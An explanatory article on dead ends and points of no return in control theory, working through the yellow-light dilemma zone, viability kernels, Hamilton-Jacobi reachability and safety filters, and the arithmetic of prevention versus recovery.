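# Irreversibility and dead ends: when keeping a system out of danger beats rescuing it

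## What a dead end is, and how it differs from a failure

A dead end is a state in which nothing has failed yet but every available course of action leads to failure. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. It appears under other names in traffic engineering, robotics, economics and climate science, and in the debate over whether people could lose control of artificial intelligence. In each field it bears on how to divide effort between keeping a system away from danger and rescuing it once danger is close. The answer depends a good deal on where the dead ends lie, which is usually hard to establish, although at a traffic light it takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

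### The yellow light

A driver approaches a junction at the speed limit when the light turns yellow. The car is too close to stop before the line and too far to get across before red. The driver has broken no rule and hit nothing, but will end up in the junction on red whatever they do. Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960), in *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, worked out when this happens and named the stretch of road the "dilemma zone".

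Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$ when the yellow appears. The driver needs a time $t$ to react, and in that time the car covers $vt$. Then it brakes at a constant rate $a$. It comes to rest after $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so braking takes another $v^2/2a$. The driver can therefore stop only from a distance of at least

$$x_{\text{stop}} = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

To get across instead, the front of the car has to reach the line, cross the junction's width $w$, and go on for one car length $L$ so that the rear is out as well. At constant speed the car covers $vY$ during a yellow of $Y$ seconds, so it can clear only from within

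$$x_{\text{clear}} = vY - (w + L).$$

If $x_{\text{clear}}$ is smaller than $x_{\text{stop}}$, a driver between the two distances can do neither.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a junction when the light turns yellow for 3 s. The driver takes 1 s to react and can brake at 3 m/s², and the junction and car together measure 25 m. Stopping takes 20 + 66.7, or about 87 m. The car can clear the junction before red only if it is within 60 − 25 = 35 m of the line. Between 35 m and 87 m, the driver has no lawful safe action. If a car 60 m away holds its speed, it reaches the line just as the light turns red and needs another 1.25 s to clear the junction. If it brakes, it crosses the line about half a second after red, still doing nearly 13 m/s, and stops some 27 m beyond. Braking looks like the cautious choice, but it keeps the car in the junction longer.

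Setting the two distances equal gives the shortest yellow that removes the zone:

$$Y_{\min} = t + \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{w+L}{v}.$$

For this car, that is 1 + 3.33 + 1.25, or about 5.6 s. Gazis and colleagues used almost the same speed in their example (45 mph) but assumed much harder braking, about 4.9 m/s², and got 4.28 s. They also timed yellow lights near Detroit and found nearly all too short. On Woodward at 11 Mile, where the limit was 45 mph, the yellow lasted 3.44 s. The formula gives 4.25 s even for a driver who reacts in three quarters of a second and then brakes very hard.

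At this junction, the driver can't avoid the problem by approaching more slowly. A slower car stops sooner but takes longer to cross, so the yellow time the formula requires is lowest at about 12 m/s, where it is still 5.1 s. With any shorter yellow, there is a zone at every steady speed, although it becomes very short at a crawl. Whoever sets the signal can remove the zone by lengthening the yellow.

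The 1960 model makes the strict assumption that the whole car must be out of the junction before the light turns red. In practice, part of that time can come from an all-red phase, when every direction has a red light. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Intersection Safety and Capacity Relevant to Signal Timing* (2025) gives the length of this phase as $(w+L)/v$, which is 1.25 s here and leaves about 4.3 s for the yellow, without changing the total. The United States has no national standard for the calculation, and agencies divide the time differently. In 2019 Phoenix capped its yellows at 5 s and moved any time beyond that into the all-red phase.

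### States, failures and the safe set

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. For the car, this is its distance from the line, its speed, the time left before red and the grip of the road. An action is anything the driver can do in that state, such as braking, holding speed or accelerating.

The failure set is the collection of states that the system must never reach, and people choose what goes in it. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on a driving aid for motor racing, puts a car in the failure set when it leaves the track or touches another vehicle. It compares the choice of failure set and permitted controls to a social contract between operator, public and policymakers. At the traffic light, the law defines the failure set. Cesme, Stevanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Change and Clearance Interval Pooled Fund Study*,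 sort US states into those with permissive, partly restrictive and fully restrictive yellow laws. A permissive law only requires the car to have entered the intersection by the time the light turns red, not to have cleared it. This makes the failure set smaller, and in the example the zone shrinks to the stretch between 60 m and 87 m.

Once the failure set $F$ is fixed, every other state is of one of two kinds. Write $u$ for a course of action and $x_u(s)$ for the state it leads to after $s$ seconds. The safe set $V$ and the set of dead ends $D$ are

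$$V = \{x : \exists u\ \forall s \ge 0,\ x_u(s) \notin F\}$$

$$D = \{x \notin F : \forall u\ \exists s > 0,\ x_u(s) \in F\}$$

A state is safe if at least one course of action avoids failure forever, and a dead end if none does. The point of no return is the boundary between the two. Mathematicians call the safe set the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as the states "from where failure can be avoided for all time". Roboticists call a dead end an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies this idea to aircraft that cannot hover or stop. If every path the aircraft can fly eventually meets the mountain, the collision is already inevitable, no matter how far away the mountain is. Computing these sets is hard largely because proving that a state is a dead end means ruling out every path,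 while a single collision-free path is enough to prove it safe.

A system can be in a dead end before it fails. The car at 60 m is still safe for the next two seconds, and a check for whether it is in the junction on red would find nothing wrong until the light changed, three seconds after the outcome was fixed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to protective controllers, similarly distinguishes the states that satisfy the safety constraints now from the smaller set in which a controller of limited strength can keep satisfying them. A safety filter, a mechanism that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones, has to test against the smaller set. Its monitor does the checking, and its fallback policy is the rule that takes over when the monitor rejects an action.

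Being in the safe set does not make every action safe. If the example junction has its full 5.6 s of yellow, a driver 90 m away when the light changes can stop comfortably. But if they hold their speed for two seconds while deciding, they will be 50 m from the line. Stopping will then take 67 m even if they brake at once, and clearing the junction will take 3.75 s, with less than 3.6 s of yellow left. Gaspard and Vladimirsky (2022), in *Optimal Driving Under Traffic Signal Uncertainty*, treat the yellow light as a control problem of this kind. They assume a yellow long enough that no dead end exists when it begins, and show that the forbidden region appears as the yellow runs out. Its outer edge, which they call the "parabola of last resort", is a curve of distance against speed on which only full braking keeps the car out of the region.

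### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it with the actions, time and resources available. Every driver who crosses a junction makes such a change, because at some point the car comes too close to stop. This does no harm if the yellow is long enough, because driving through still works. Traffic engineers sometimes call this moment the "point of no return". The University of Idaho's *Intergreen Time* uses the term this way when it advises that cars past that point should have time to cross. This sense is looser than the one defined above, since those drivers have lost one option and not all of them.

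Pilots pass a point of no return on every take-off. Beyond a speed called V1, the crew can no longer count on stopping within the runway, so the *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 guide to hazard analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, lists braking after V1 among the things that must not happen. The crew is committed to flying, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly. Some harm can be reversed, as when a garage repairs a dented bumper. A dead end is bad because the irreversible loss takes away the last course of action that avoided failure.

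Prevention keeps a system from entering a dead end or a critical state close to one, while recovery gets it out of a critical state before it fails. By definition, a system can't recover from a dead end. If a rescue succeeds, either the state was never a dead end or someone used an action that had not been counted as available. Inside a dead end, people can only limit the damage, for instance by sounding the horn. Because people misjudge distances and react late, a careful designer also keeps a margin before the point of no return.

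### A dead end for whom?

The boundary moves with what the driver and the car can do. The table changes one thing at a time in the example.

| Change | Can stop from | Can clear from within | No safe action between | Yellow that removes the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 m | 35 m | 35 and 87 m | 5.6 s |
| Braking at 5 m/s² | 60 m | 35 m | 35 and 60 m | 4.3 s |
| No reaction delay | 67 m | 35 m | 35 and 67 m | 4.6 s |
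| A 20 m lorry for a 5 m car | 87 m | 20 m | 20 and 87 m | 6.3 s |
| Car need only enter before red | 87 m | 60 m | 60 and 87 m | 4.3 s |

The third row is for an automated car. *Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals* (2016) derives the 1960 formula for such a car, without the reaction term.

Traffic researchers still define the zone by comfortable braking, as in *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a study of how individual drivers respond to yellow lights, so part of the zone disappears if the driver brakes harder. Gazis and colleagues put maximum braking under ideal conditions at about 0.6 g, or 5.9 m/s², which stops the example car in 54 m. A driver 70 m away can therefore stop, though doing so is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind. At 45 m there is still no safe option, because the car cannot stop in time and accelerating at 1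 m/s² gains only 2 m in the two seconds left after the driver has reacted. An analyst who writes "no safe action exists" has therefore always assumed a list of possible actions, and the claim is wrong if that list omits a safe one.

Chang, Franz and Lu (2012) conclude in *Design and Evaluation of a Dynamic Dilemma Zone System* that a fast junction has several dilemma zones, which differ between cautious and aggressive drivers and between vehicles. They warn that the term is also used for the range in which between 10 and 90 per cent of drivers decide to stop. Drivers in that range may have two safe options and disagree about which to take, which can also cause accidents but is not a dead end.

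Whether a state is a dead end can depend on what the driver knows as well as what the car can do. Suppose a driver 60 m from an intersection faces either a dry road with a 3 s yellow or a wet road with a 5.6 s yellow. On the dry road, the car can brake at 6 m/s² and stop in 53 m, but it cannot clear the intersection in time. On the wet road, where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it can clear the intersection but cannot stop before it. Each case has a safe action, but a driver who cannot tell the cases apart has no action that is sure to work, so for that driver the state is effectively a dead end.

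### Hazards and accidents

A car that enters a junction on red crashes only if another car is in the way. Safety engineers have separate terms for the dangerous state and the event it can lead to. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines an accident as an undesired event that results in a loss, and a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state, but whether anybody dies depends on the wind and on who lives nearby.

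The line belongs there because the plant's designers can do something about the release, whereas they cannot choose the wind, and towns tend to grow towards factories over the years. An operator can promise to stay out of a hazardous state, but nobody can promise to have no accidents. A hazard should therefore not be a state the system has to be in to do its job. Two aircraft in the air could collide, but they have to fly, so the hazard in air traffic control is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation.

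The yellow-light model follows this advice by defining its failure set as "in the junction on red", a hazard, rather than "collision", an accident. If the failure set held only collisions, a driver who ran the light at an empty crossing would count as safe, and the record would make driving look safer than it was. At one Maryland junction, US 40 at Red Toad Road, Chang and colleagues report 89 crashes from 2000 to 2010, and judge that adequate dilemma-zone protection could have prevented 40 of them. Drivers were presumably caught in the zone there far more often than that, mostly without crashing.

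Hazardous states and dead ends overlap, but they are not the same. Two aircraft that have come too close can usually still turn away, so the *STPA Handbook* adds a second requirement that somebody detect the violation and act to prevent a collision. Aircraft that can still turn away are in a hazardous state but remain in the safe set. Engineers deliberately set the separation limit well short of the point of no return to leave time for recovery.

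Staying out of hazardous states is easiest where doing nothing is safe, as with a missile that nobody launches. Leveson contrasts this with medicine, where prescribing a doubtful drug may harm the patient, but withholding it may let the patient die of the disease. The failure set should include both outcomes. The driver at 60 m is in the same position, because braking and not braking both carry risk.

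## How to work out which states are dead ends

The driver at the yellow light has only two options worth comparing, so two distance formulas are enough to find the dead ends. Most systems offer a new choice at every step, and the possible sequences soon become too many to check one at a time. Engineers instead work backwards from failure. They find the states that fail at the next step whatever anyone does, then the states that can only lead to those, and repeat until they find no new ones.

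### What the analyst has to supply

Suppose a lorry has broken down on a motorway and a car is coming up behind it. Before computing which states are dead ends, an analyst has to define the failure set, list the actions, model the dynamics and bound the disturbances. The failure set could be every state in which the gap to the lorry is below zero. The actions could be braking at up to 6 m/s², coasting and accelerating. The dynamics are the rules that determine the next gap and speed from the present gap, speed and action. A disturbance is anything the driver does not choose that affects the outcome, such as a wet patch. Disturbances need a bound because no moving car is safe on a road that might have no grip.

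Mistakes in these inputs cause errors in the computed safe set, usually in a predictable direction. Leaving steering off the list of actions makes some safe states look like dead ends, as leaving out hard braking did at the yellow light. If the analyst forgets a kind of failure or assumes disturbances are milder than they really are, some dead ends will look safe. A wrong model of the dynamics can cause either kind of error.

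### The trimming algorithm

When the states and actions are few enough to list, a short procedure called the viability kernel algorithm finds the safe set:

1. Start with all the states that have not failed.
2. Strike out every state whose actions all lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until a full pass strikes out nothing.

The remaining states form the safe set, and the struck-out states are the dead ends. Each remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so a controller can keep choosing such actions forever. The pass in which a state is struck out also gives the longest possible delay before failure. A state struck out in the third pass fails within three steps, whatever the controller does.

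*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a toy spaceship that hovers above the ground. The ship has five states, and state 5 is a crash. Gravity gets stronger near the ground, and at each step the ship can fall freely or fire its thrusters at one of two levels.

The starting set is {1, 2, 3, 4}. In state 4, gravity is too strong for either thruster level, so all three actions end in a crash, and state 4 drops out in the first pass. The second pass rechecks states 1, 2 and 3 because actions that lead to state 4 are no longer acceptable. State 3 stays in the set, although only one of its three actions holds the ship where it is and the other two lose it. States 1 and 2 also have safe actions. Nothing drops out in this pass, so the procedure stops, and the safe set is {1, 2, 3}.

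A ship in state 3 can never return to state 1 or 2, so its descent was irreversible. But state 3 is not a dead end, because the ship can hover there forever.

State 3 is still worse than a state with several safe actions, but a list of safe states does not show this. Heim and colleagues define a safety measure that counts the safe actions left in each state. The measure is 1 in state 3 and 0 in state 4. If a fault in state 3 replaced the pilot's choice with one of the three actions at random, the ship would have a one in three chance of staying safe. Where actions vary continuously, like the angle of a leg, the measure is the size of the safe range. A designer who expects disturbances can set a minimum and allow only actions that lead to states above it.

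The measure can distinguish between designs that have the same safe states. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, ran the trimming algorithm on two models of a running leg, using a grid of 800 heights by 800 landing angles. Both legs had the same safe states, but the one with the nonlinear spring had many more safe combinations of height and angle, which leaves more room for controller error. In both models, almost every action that avoided an immediate fall also kept the runner safe for good, so there were hardly any dead ends.

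Dead ends can also fill much of the state space. In a continuous version of the spaceship, the 2019 paper measures position $s$ downwards, with the ground at $s = 2$. Gravity pulls the ship down at a speed of $0.1 + \tanh(0.75s)$, and full thrust reduces that speed by 0.5. These speeds balance at $s \approx 0.56$. Between there and the ground, the ship sinks even on full thrust, so every position in that range is a dead end. The failure occurs only when the ship hits the ground, which takes about 2.6 seconds from $s = 1$ on full thrust.

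To apply trimming to a continuous system, the analyst divides the space into a grid. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, a 2017 paper on racing cars, notes that trimming on a finite grid always ends after finitely many passes, and that the result converges to the true answer as the grid gets finer. The paper's guarantee that the result is never too large holds only for a slightly extended version of the dynamics, so a coarse grid can still leave a dead end in the result.

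The approach goes back at least to the early 1970s. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, studied how feedback can guarantee that a system stays in a chosen region despite disturbances. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, studied when feedback can keep it there forever, and how the region that is safe for $n$ steps behaves as $n$ grows without limit. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory from 1976 onwards, with economies and living populations in mind as much as machines. He took his cue from the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*, using "chance" for the many futures that are possible and "necessity" for the constraints a system must obey to survive.

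### The safety value function

Trimming sorts states into safe and unsafe. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that takes its name from a partial differential equation, gives each state a number instead. Let $l(s)$ be the distance to failure in state $s$, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, and let $s'$ be the state that follows when the controller takes action $a$. The safety value function is

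$$V(s) = \min\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the smallest distance to failure that the system will have from state $s$ onward if the controller acts as well as possible. Taking the maximum selects the best action, and taking the minimum keeps the smallest distance along the way.

If $V(s)$ is negative, either $l(s)$ is negative and the system has already failed, or $l(s)$ is not negative but every action leads to a state where $V$ is negative. In the second case, the state is a dead end. Where $V$ is exactly zero, the best path reaches the edge of failure without crossing it, so the zero line of $V$ is the point of no return.

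For the car behind the broken-down lorry, $l$ is the gap $d$. The best action is full braking, and the gap is smallest when the car comes to rest, after using up its braking distance. So for a car moving at speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$,

$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 6 m/s² of braking, the braking distance is 900/12 = 75 m, so the car reaches the point of no return 75 m from the lorry. With 60 m of clear road left, $V$ is −15 m. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from there, the car hits the lorry 2.8 seconds later at about 13 m/s.

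We can check the formula against the equation one second at a time. At 100 m and 30 m/s, $V$ is 25 m. After a second of full braking, the car is 73 m away at 24 m/s, and $V$ is still 73 − 48 = 25 m. If it coasts for that second instead, it is 70 m away at 30 m/s, and $V$ is −5 m, so the car is in a dead end.

Emergency braking is a common example in the field. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it to illustrate safe regions, and *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses the same formula to show why the gap alone is a poor safety test.

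*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in practice. An engineer chooses a score for trajectories, computes the value function $V$, gets the answer from its sign and builds a controller from it. The same function therefore marks the boundary and supplies the action to take there. A safety filter can let the normal controller run until $V$ gets close to zero, then switch to the action that keeps $V$ highest.

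### Worst cases and probabilities

So far the car has always braked at 6 m/s². Suppose a wet road can take away up to 1 m/s² of that. The analyst can treat the disturbance $w$ as an opponent who always does the most damage within its bound:

$$V(s) = \min\{\,l(s),\ \max_a \min_w V(s')\,\}.$$

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses this form of the equation, in which the imagined opponent can respond to the controller's current action but cannot know its future ones. For the car, the worst case is braking at 5 m/s² all the way, which moves the point of no return out from 75 m to 90 m.

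A car travelling at 30 m/s and 80 m away is now outside the worst-case safe set, but it is not strictly a dead end, since full braking will stop it in time if the road is dry. Worst-case analysis groups hopeless states with merely risky ones, which is sensible when deciding where not to go. Deciding whether a rescue is worth attempting requires separating them, for instance by computing $V$ again with the most favourable disturbance. By that calculation, the car is beyond saving only if it is less than 75 m away.

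A worst-case analysis is more cautious when its bound on the disturbance is looser. In a standard two-aircraft test problem, the disturbance is the other pilot, who is trying to collide. Pilots in ordinary traffic don't try to collide, so the computed safe set excludes many encounters that would end harmlessly.

Some noise has no useful bound. A gust of any strength may be possible, only increasingly unlikely, and then no state may be safe in the worst case. The analyst has to ask instead for the probability of getting through a given number of steps. Let $p_N(s)$ be the best achievable probability of avoiding failure for $N$ steps from state $s$. It is 0 in failed states, and $p_0$ is 1 everywhere else. For the remaining cases,

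$$p_N(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{N-1}(s')\,],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random next states. The safe set then consists of the states where $p_N$ exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 99 per cent.

A claim that a noisy system is "safe" means little without the period it covers. Suppose a gust has a 1 per cent chance at each step of knocking the toy spaceship from state 3 into state 4. The chance that the ship is still in state 3 after 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. After 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 per cent, and over an unlimited time the ship is certain to crash. For a 99 per cent chance of staying out of state 4 for 100 steps, the risk at each step would have to be about 0.01 per cent.

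In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) keep the stricter standard and count a state as safe only if some policy avoids failure with probability one. They can do so because in their models an action always has the same result, and only the choice of action is random. They also found that a policy trained with extra reward for varying its choices stays further from the forbidden states and copes better with noise in its actions, but takes a longer route. This supports using the number of safe actions as a measure of slack.

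*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another formulation, which averages the value function itself over the random next states. The result is an average margin, not a probability of survival. If an action leads to a state with a margin of +10 nine times in ten and otherwise to a dead end with a margin of −5, the average is +8.5, which looks safe even though one attempt in ten reaches a dead end.

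### Why the computation explodes

A grid needs a point for every combination of values, so each extra variable multiplies the work. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, solved the two-aircraft problem on a grid with 81 points for each of its three variables, or 531,441 points in total. Six variables at the same resolution would need about 280 billion points, and the 13-variable drone they also studied would need more than $10^{24}$.

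Sometimes a problem can be described with fewer variables. The two-aircraft problem has six variables if each plane has its own position and heading, but only three if the analyst tracks one plane relative to the other, and the answer is the same. Most systems are harder to simplify. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit of grid methods at fewer than six variables. Heim and Spröwitz reported that special methods for particular classes of system can handle six to ten.

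A neural network that takes a state and returns an estimate of $V$ can replace the grid. Training adjusts the network until its estimates roughly satisfy the equation at a large sample of states. Feng and colleagues start from the end of the time horizon and train backwards in short stretches, freezing each one before starting the next. They learned accurate value functions for test problems with up to 80 variables, and a safety filter they trained in simulation kept a physical model car from colliding on a track.

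Learning over an unlimited horizon runs into a difficulty with the equation itself, which has more than one solution. If $l$ is never lower than −50, a function equal to −100 in every state satisfies it perfectly and marks the whole world as a dead end. Calculation on a grid avoids this by starting from $V = l$ and working downwards, but a learner that starts from random guesses has no such protection. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the problem learnable with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

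$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\}.$$

This version has exactly one solution, which approaches the original $V$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

The discount can cause dead ends to be classed as safe, because it gives distant failures less weight. Suppose $l$ is 1 in every state that has not failed and −1 after a crash. A state from which a crash is certain in exactly $k$ steps then has a discounted value of $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a crash 100 steps away, the value is +0.27, which counts as safe. For this reason, a 2024 survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this type of solution as a good approximation but not an exact one. The *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator*, from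 July 2026, uses a different discounted equation whose zero line coincides with the true boundary.

A formal reachability computation can also start from an approximation and repair it. Tonkens and colleagues do this with learned or hand-made value functions, which may be unsafe. One version updates only the regions that need it, so it is fast enough to run while a robot is moving. In their experiments, ground robots and small drones used this method to adapt to new obstacles and to wind that the original model had left out.

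### Why the direction of an error matters

A computed safe set can be too small or too large. If it is too small, the safety filter overrides the normal controller unnecessarily, which slows the system or reduces its performance. If it is too large, it contains dead ends. The filter then lets the system enter them, and by the time it intervenes, no action can help.

DeepReach, an earlier neural method, penalises both errors equally during training. Givens and colleagues instead trained the network to estimate slightly below the true value function, by an adjustable margin $\epsilon$. They used both methods as safety filters on four systems and counted collisions. The starting points were some distance from danger, but nobody had checked that they were safe, so even a perfect filter might not have prevented every crash.

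| System | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, DeepReach | Collisions, ConDR | Time overriding, DeepReach | Time overriding, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, 3 variables | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| Two aircraft, 6 variables | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Drone, 13 variables | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

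The cautious version collided less often on every system, usually while intervening hardly any more. On the drone, the filter intervened more than twice as often, though still for only a small part of the flight.

In the six-variable aircraft problem, DeepReach's unsafe set overlapped the true one by 95.0 per cent and ConDR's by 92.4 per cent, so an ordinary accuracy score would favour DeepReach. But DeepReach classified 1.2 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06 per cent for ConDR. The overlap score gives this error the same weight as classifying a safe state as unsafe, which is wrong when a system that enters the unsafe set cannot leave it.

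The margin also gives some protection against a faulty model. In tests where the pursuing aircraft was faster and the fleeing one slower than the filter assumed, each filter's collision rate stayed the same until the change in speed was roughly as large as $\epsilon$, then rose. A larger $\epsilon$ protects against a larger mismatch but excludes more states that are actually safe.

None of this restores the guarantee of an exact solution. In trials of the six-variable problem that began only from states verified as safe, 2.1 per cent of ConDR's runs still ended in a collision. Against a pursuer that had learned to attack, the figure was 7.8 per cent. The proof covers the function that the network is trained to learn, but the trained network only approximates that function.

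Shrinking the safe set too far can also do harm. When Givens and colleagues removed the part of the training that keeps the boundary tight, the network classified every state as unsafe, so the filter was always in control. In the three-variable runs, 35 per cent ended in a collision, against 18 per cent with no filter. A value function like that probably contains little information about which way to steer.

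## When prevention beats recovery, and when it does not

A rough estimate of where the dead ends lie does not settle how to divide resources between prevention and recovery. Two probabilities are enough to show why prevention can be the better choice and when it is not.

### The argument in two numbers

Let $p$ be the chance that a run of the system enters a critical state, and $r$ the chance that it then gets out before it fails. A loss takes both an entry and a failed rescue, so

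$$P(\text{loss}) = p(1-r).$$

In a dead end, $r$ is zero by definition, so the chance of loss is simply $p$, and only prevention can lower it.

Usually only some critical states are dead ends. With $p$ = 2% and $r$ = 50%, one run in a hundred ends in a loss. Cutting $p$ to 1% or raising $r$ to 75% would halve that risk, and the two are equally effective under the formula. But suppose nine entries in ten lead straight into a dead end, so that $r$ can't exceed 10%. The best possible rescue then leaves a 1.8% chance of loss, while halving $p$ reduces it to 1% even if nobody attempts a rescue.

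Small risks add up over repeated runs, as they did for the toy spaceship, so a low ceiling on $r$ becomes more serious. A system that is 99.9% safe per round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Raising that chance to 99% means cutting the risk of loss per round to about 1 in 100,000. If $p$ stays at 2%, rescue has to work 1,999 times out of 2,000. If $r$ can't exceed 10%, $p$ has to fall to about 1 in 90,000. If rescue can be made to work 99 times in 100, $p$ only has to fall to 1 in 1,000.

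Cost can reverse the ranking. An operator pays for prevention on every run, but pays for most of a rescue only after an entry. Suppose prevention costs $k$ per run and lowers the chance of entry from $p$ to $p'$, a rescue attempt costs $m$, and a loss costs $H$. Prevention alone then costs $k + p'H$ per run on average, and recovery alone costs $pm + p(1-r)H$. Prevention is cheaper when

$$k < pm + [\,p(1-r) - p'\,]H.$$

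The table takes $p$ = 2%, $p'$ = 1%, a rescue that costs 10,000 and a loss that costs 1 million.

| Chance that rescue works | Average cost per run, recovery alone | Most worth paying per run for prevention instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody attempts it) | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 18,200 | 8,200 |
| 50% | 10,200 | 200 |
| 75% | 5,200 | nothing |

These figures treat prevention and rescue as alternatives. An operator who already has a rescue service that works half the time should still pay up to 5,100 per run to add prevention, because each entry avoided saves the cost of a rescue and half the cost of a loss. The formula also leaves out the cost of maintaining a rescue service between emergencies, such as firefighters' wages between fires.

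### Defence in layers

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) conclude in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* that, with a large enough budget, it is usually best to invest in all three layers of defence, which are prevention, response and resilience. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. If a risk gets past these layers with probabilities $c$, $g$ and $e$, each conditional on its having passed the one before, the chance of extinction is $c \cdot g \cdot e$, so halving any one of them halves that chance.

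The arithmetic is the same as before, with $c$ replacing $p$ and $g \cdot e$ replacing $1-r$. Raising $r$ from 50% to 75% helps as much as halving $p$ because it halves $1-r$. The two conclusions differ only in the assumption about whether anyone can reduce the later factors. In a dead end no one can, so $1-r$ stays at 100%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues allow for this. They argue that if a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so $g$ is close to 1 and "prohibitively hard" to reduce. They would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production. Securing food production helps because their failure set contains only extinction. If it included every global catastrophe, the world would be in a dead end as soon as an asteroid on course to hit it was too close to deflect.

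Comparing absolute changes in $p$ and $r$ can be misleading. With $p$ = 2% and $r$ = 50%, taking one percentage point off $p$ prevents 25 times as many losses as adding one point to $r$, but the first change removes half of all entries, while the second improves rescue only slightly. It is more useful to compare how many times a given budget can halve $p$ with how many times it can halve $1 - r$.

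Their reason for spreading the money is that each halving is usually harder than the last. Suppose the first halving of any layer's chance of failing costs one unit, and each further halving for the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. Seven units spent on one layer buy three halvings and cut the risk to an eighth. The same seven units spread over three layers buy five halvings and cut the risk to a thirty-second. If the response layer can't be improved, six units buy four halvings across the other two and cut the risk to a sixteenth. If only prevention works, all seven units should go there. Someone with a single unit should spend it on whichever layer's chance of failing is cheapest to halve.

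Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between the layers, which can matter a great deal. Prevention helps only if it stops entries from which the system would not recover. Suppose the system always recovers from half of all entries and the other half are dead ends, so $r$ is 50%. A measure that prevents only the recoverable entries halves $p$ but also reduces $r$ to zero, so the system reaches a dead end just as often as before.

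### The bow-tie diagram

Safety managers often draw prevention and recovery as a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the "top event", the moment when control is lost. Threats that could cause it are on the left, and its possible consequences are on the right. Prevention controls are placed between the threats and the knot, and recovery controls are placed between the knot and the consequences.

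Guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) divides prevention controls into those that eliminate a threat and those that stop a threat that does occur from causing the top event. Regular inspections help prevent a tyre blow-out on a motorway. If a tyre bursts anyway, the driver can steer into the skid to keep control. Both measures are prevention if the top event is losing control of the car. An analyst who made the burst tyre the top event would list the steering under recovery.

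The analyst therefore partly chooses where to place the knot, but a poor choice can make the diagram misleading. If the top event lies beyond the point of no return, the controls to its right cannot avert failure, however many the analyst draws. The CAA recommends including weak controls and using colour to show how effective each one is, which would at least make this problem visible.

### Longer yellow lights

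A longer yellow light is meant to keep drivers from being caught where they can neither stop nor clear the intersection. In *Investigating Road Users' Compliance with Yellow and Clearance Time Intervals*, Wu, Karimpour and Jalali Khalilabadi (2023) studied twelve intersections in Phoenix, chosen largely for their crash records and crash risk. They left the yellow unchanged at some sites. At others they lengthened it permanently, increased it in small steps, or alternated between the old and new settings every two weeks.

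Red-light running fell significantly at the sites with longer yellows and did not change significantly at the control sites. The sites where the setting alternated are the most persuasive evidence. Places picked for a bad record often improve by themselves, but that wouldn't make violations fall and rise with the signal setting. For through traffic, lengthening the yellow by only 0.1 to 0.2 s gave no clear result. *Understanding Drivers' Compliance Behavior* (Jalali Khalilabadi, Karimpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that violations fell by an average of 83% for through traffic and 72% for left turns.

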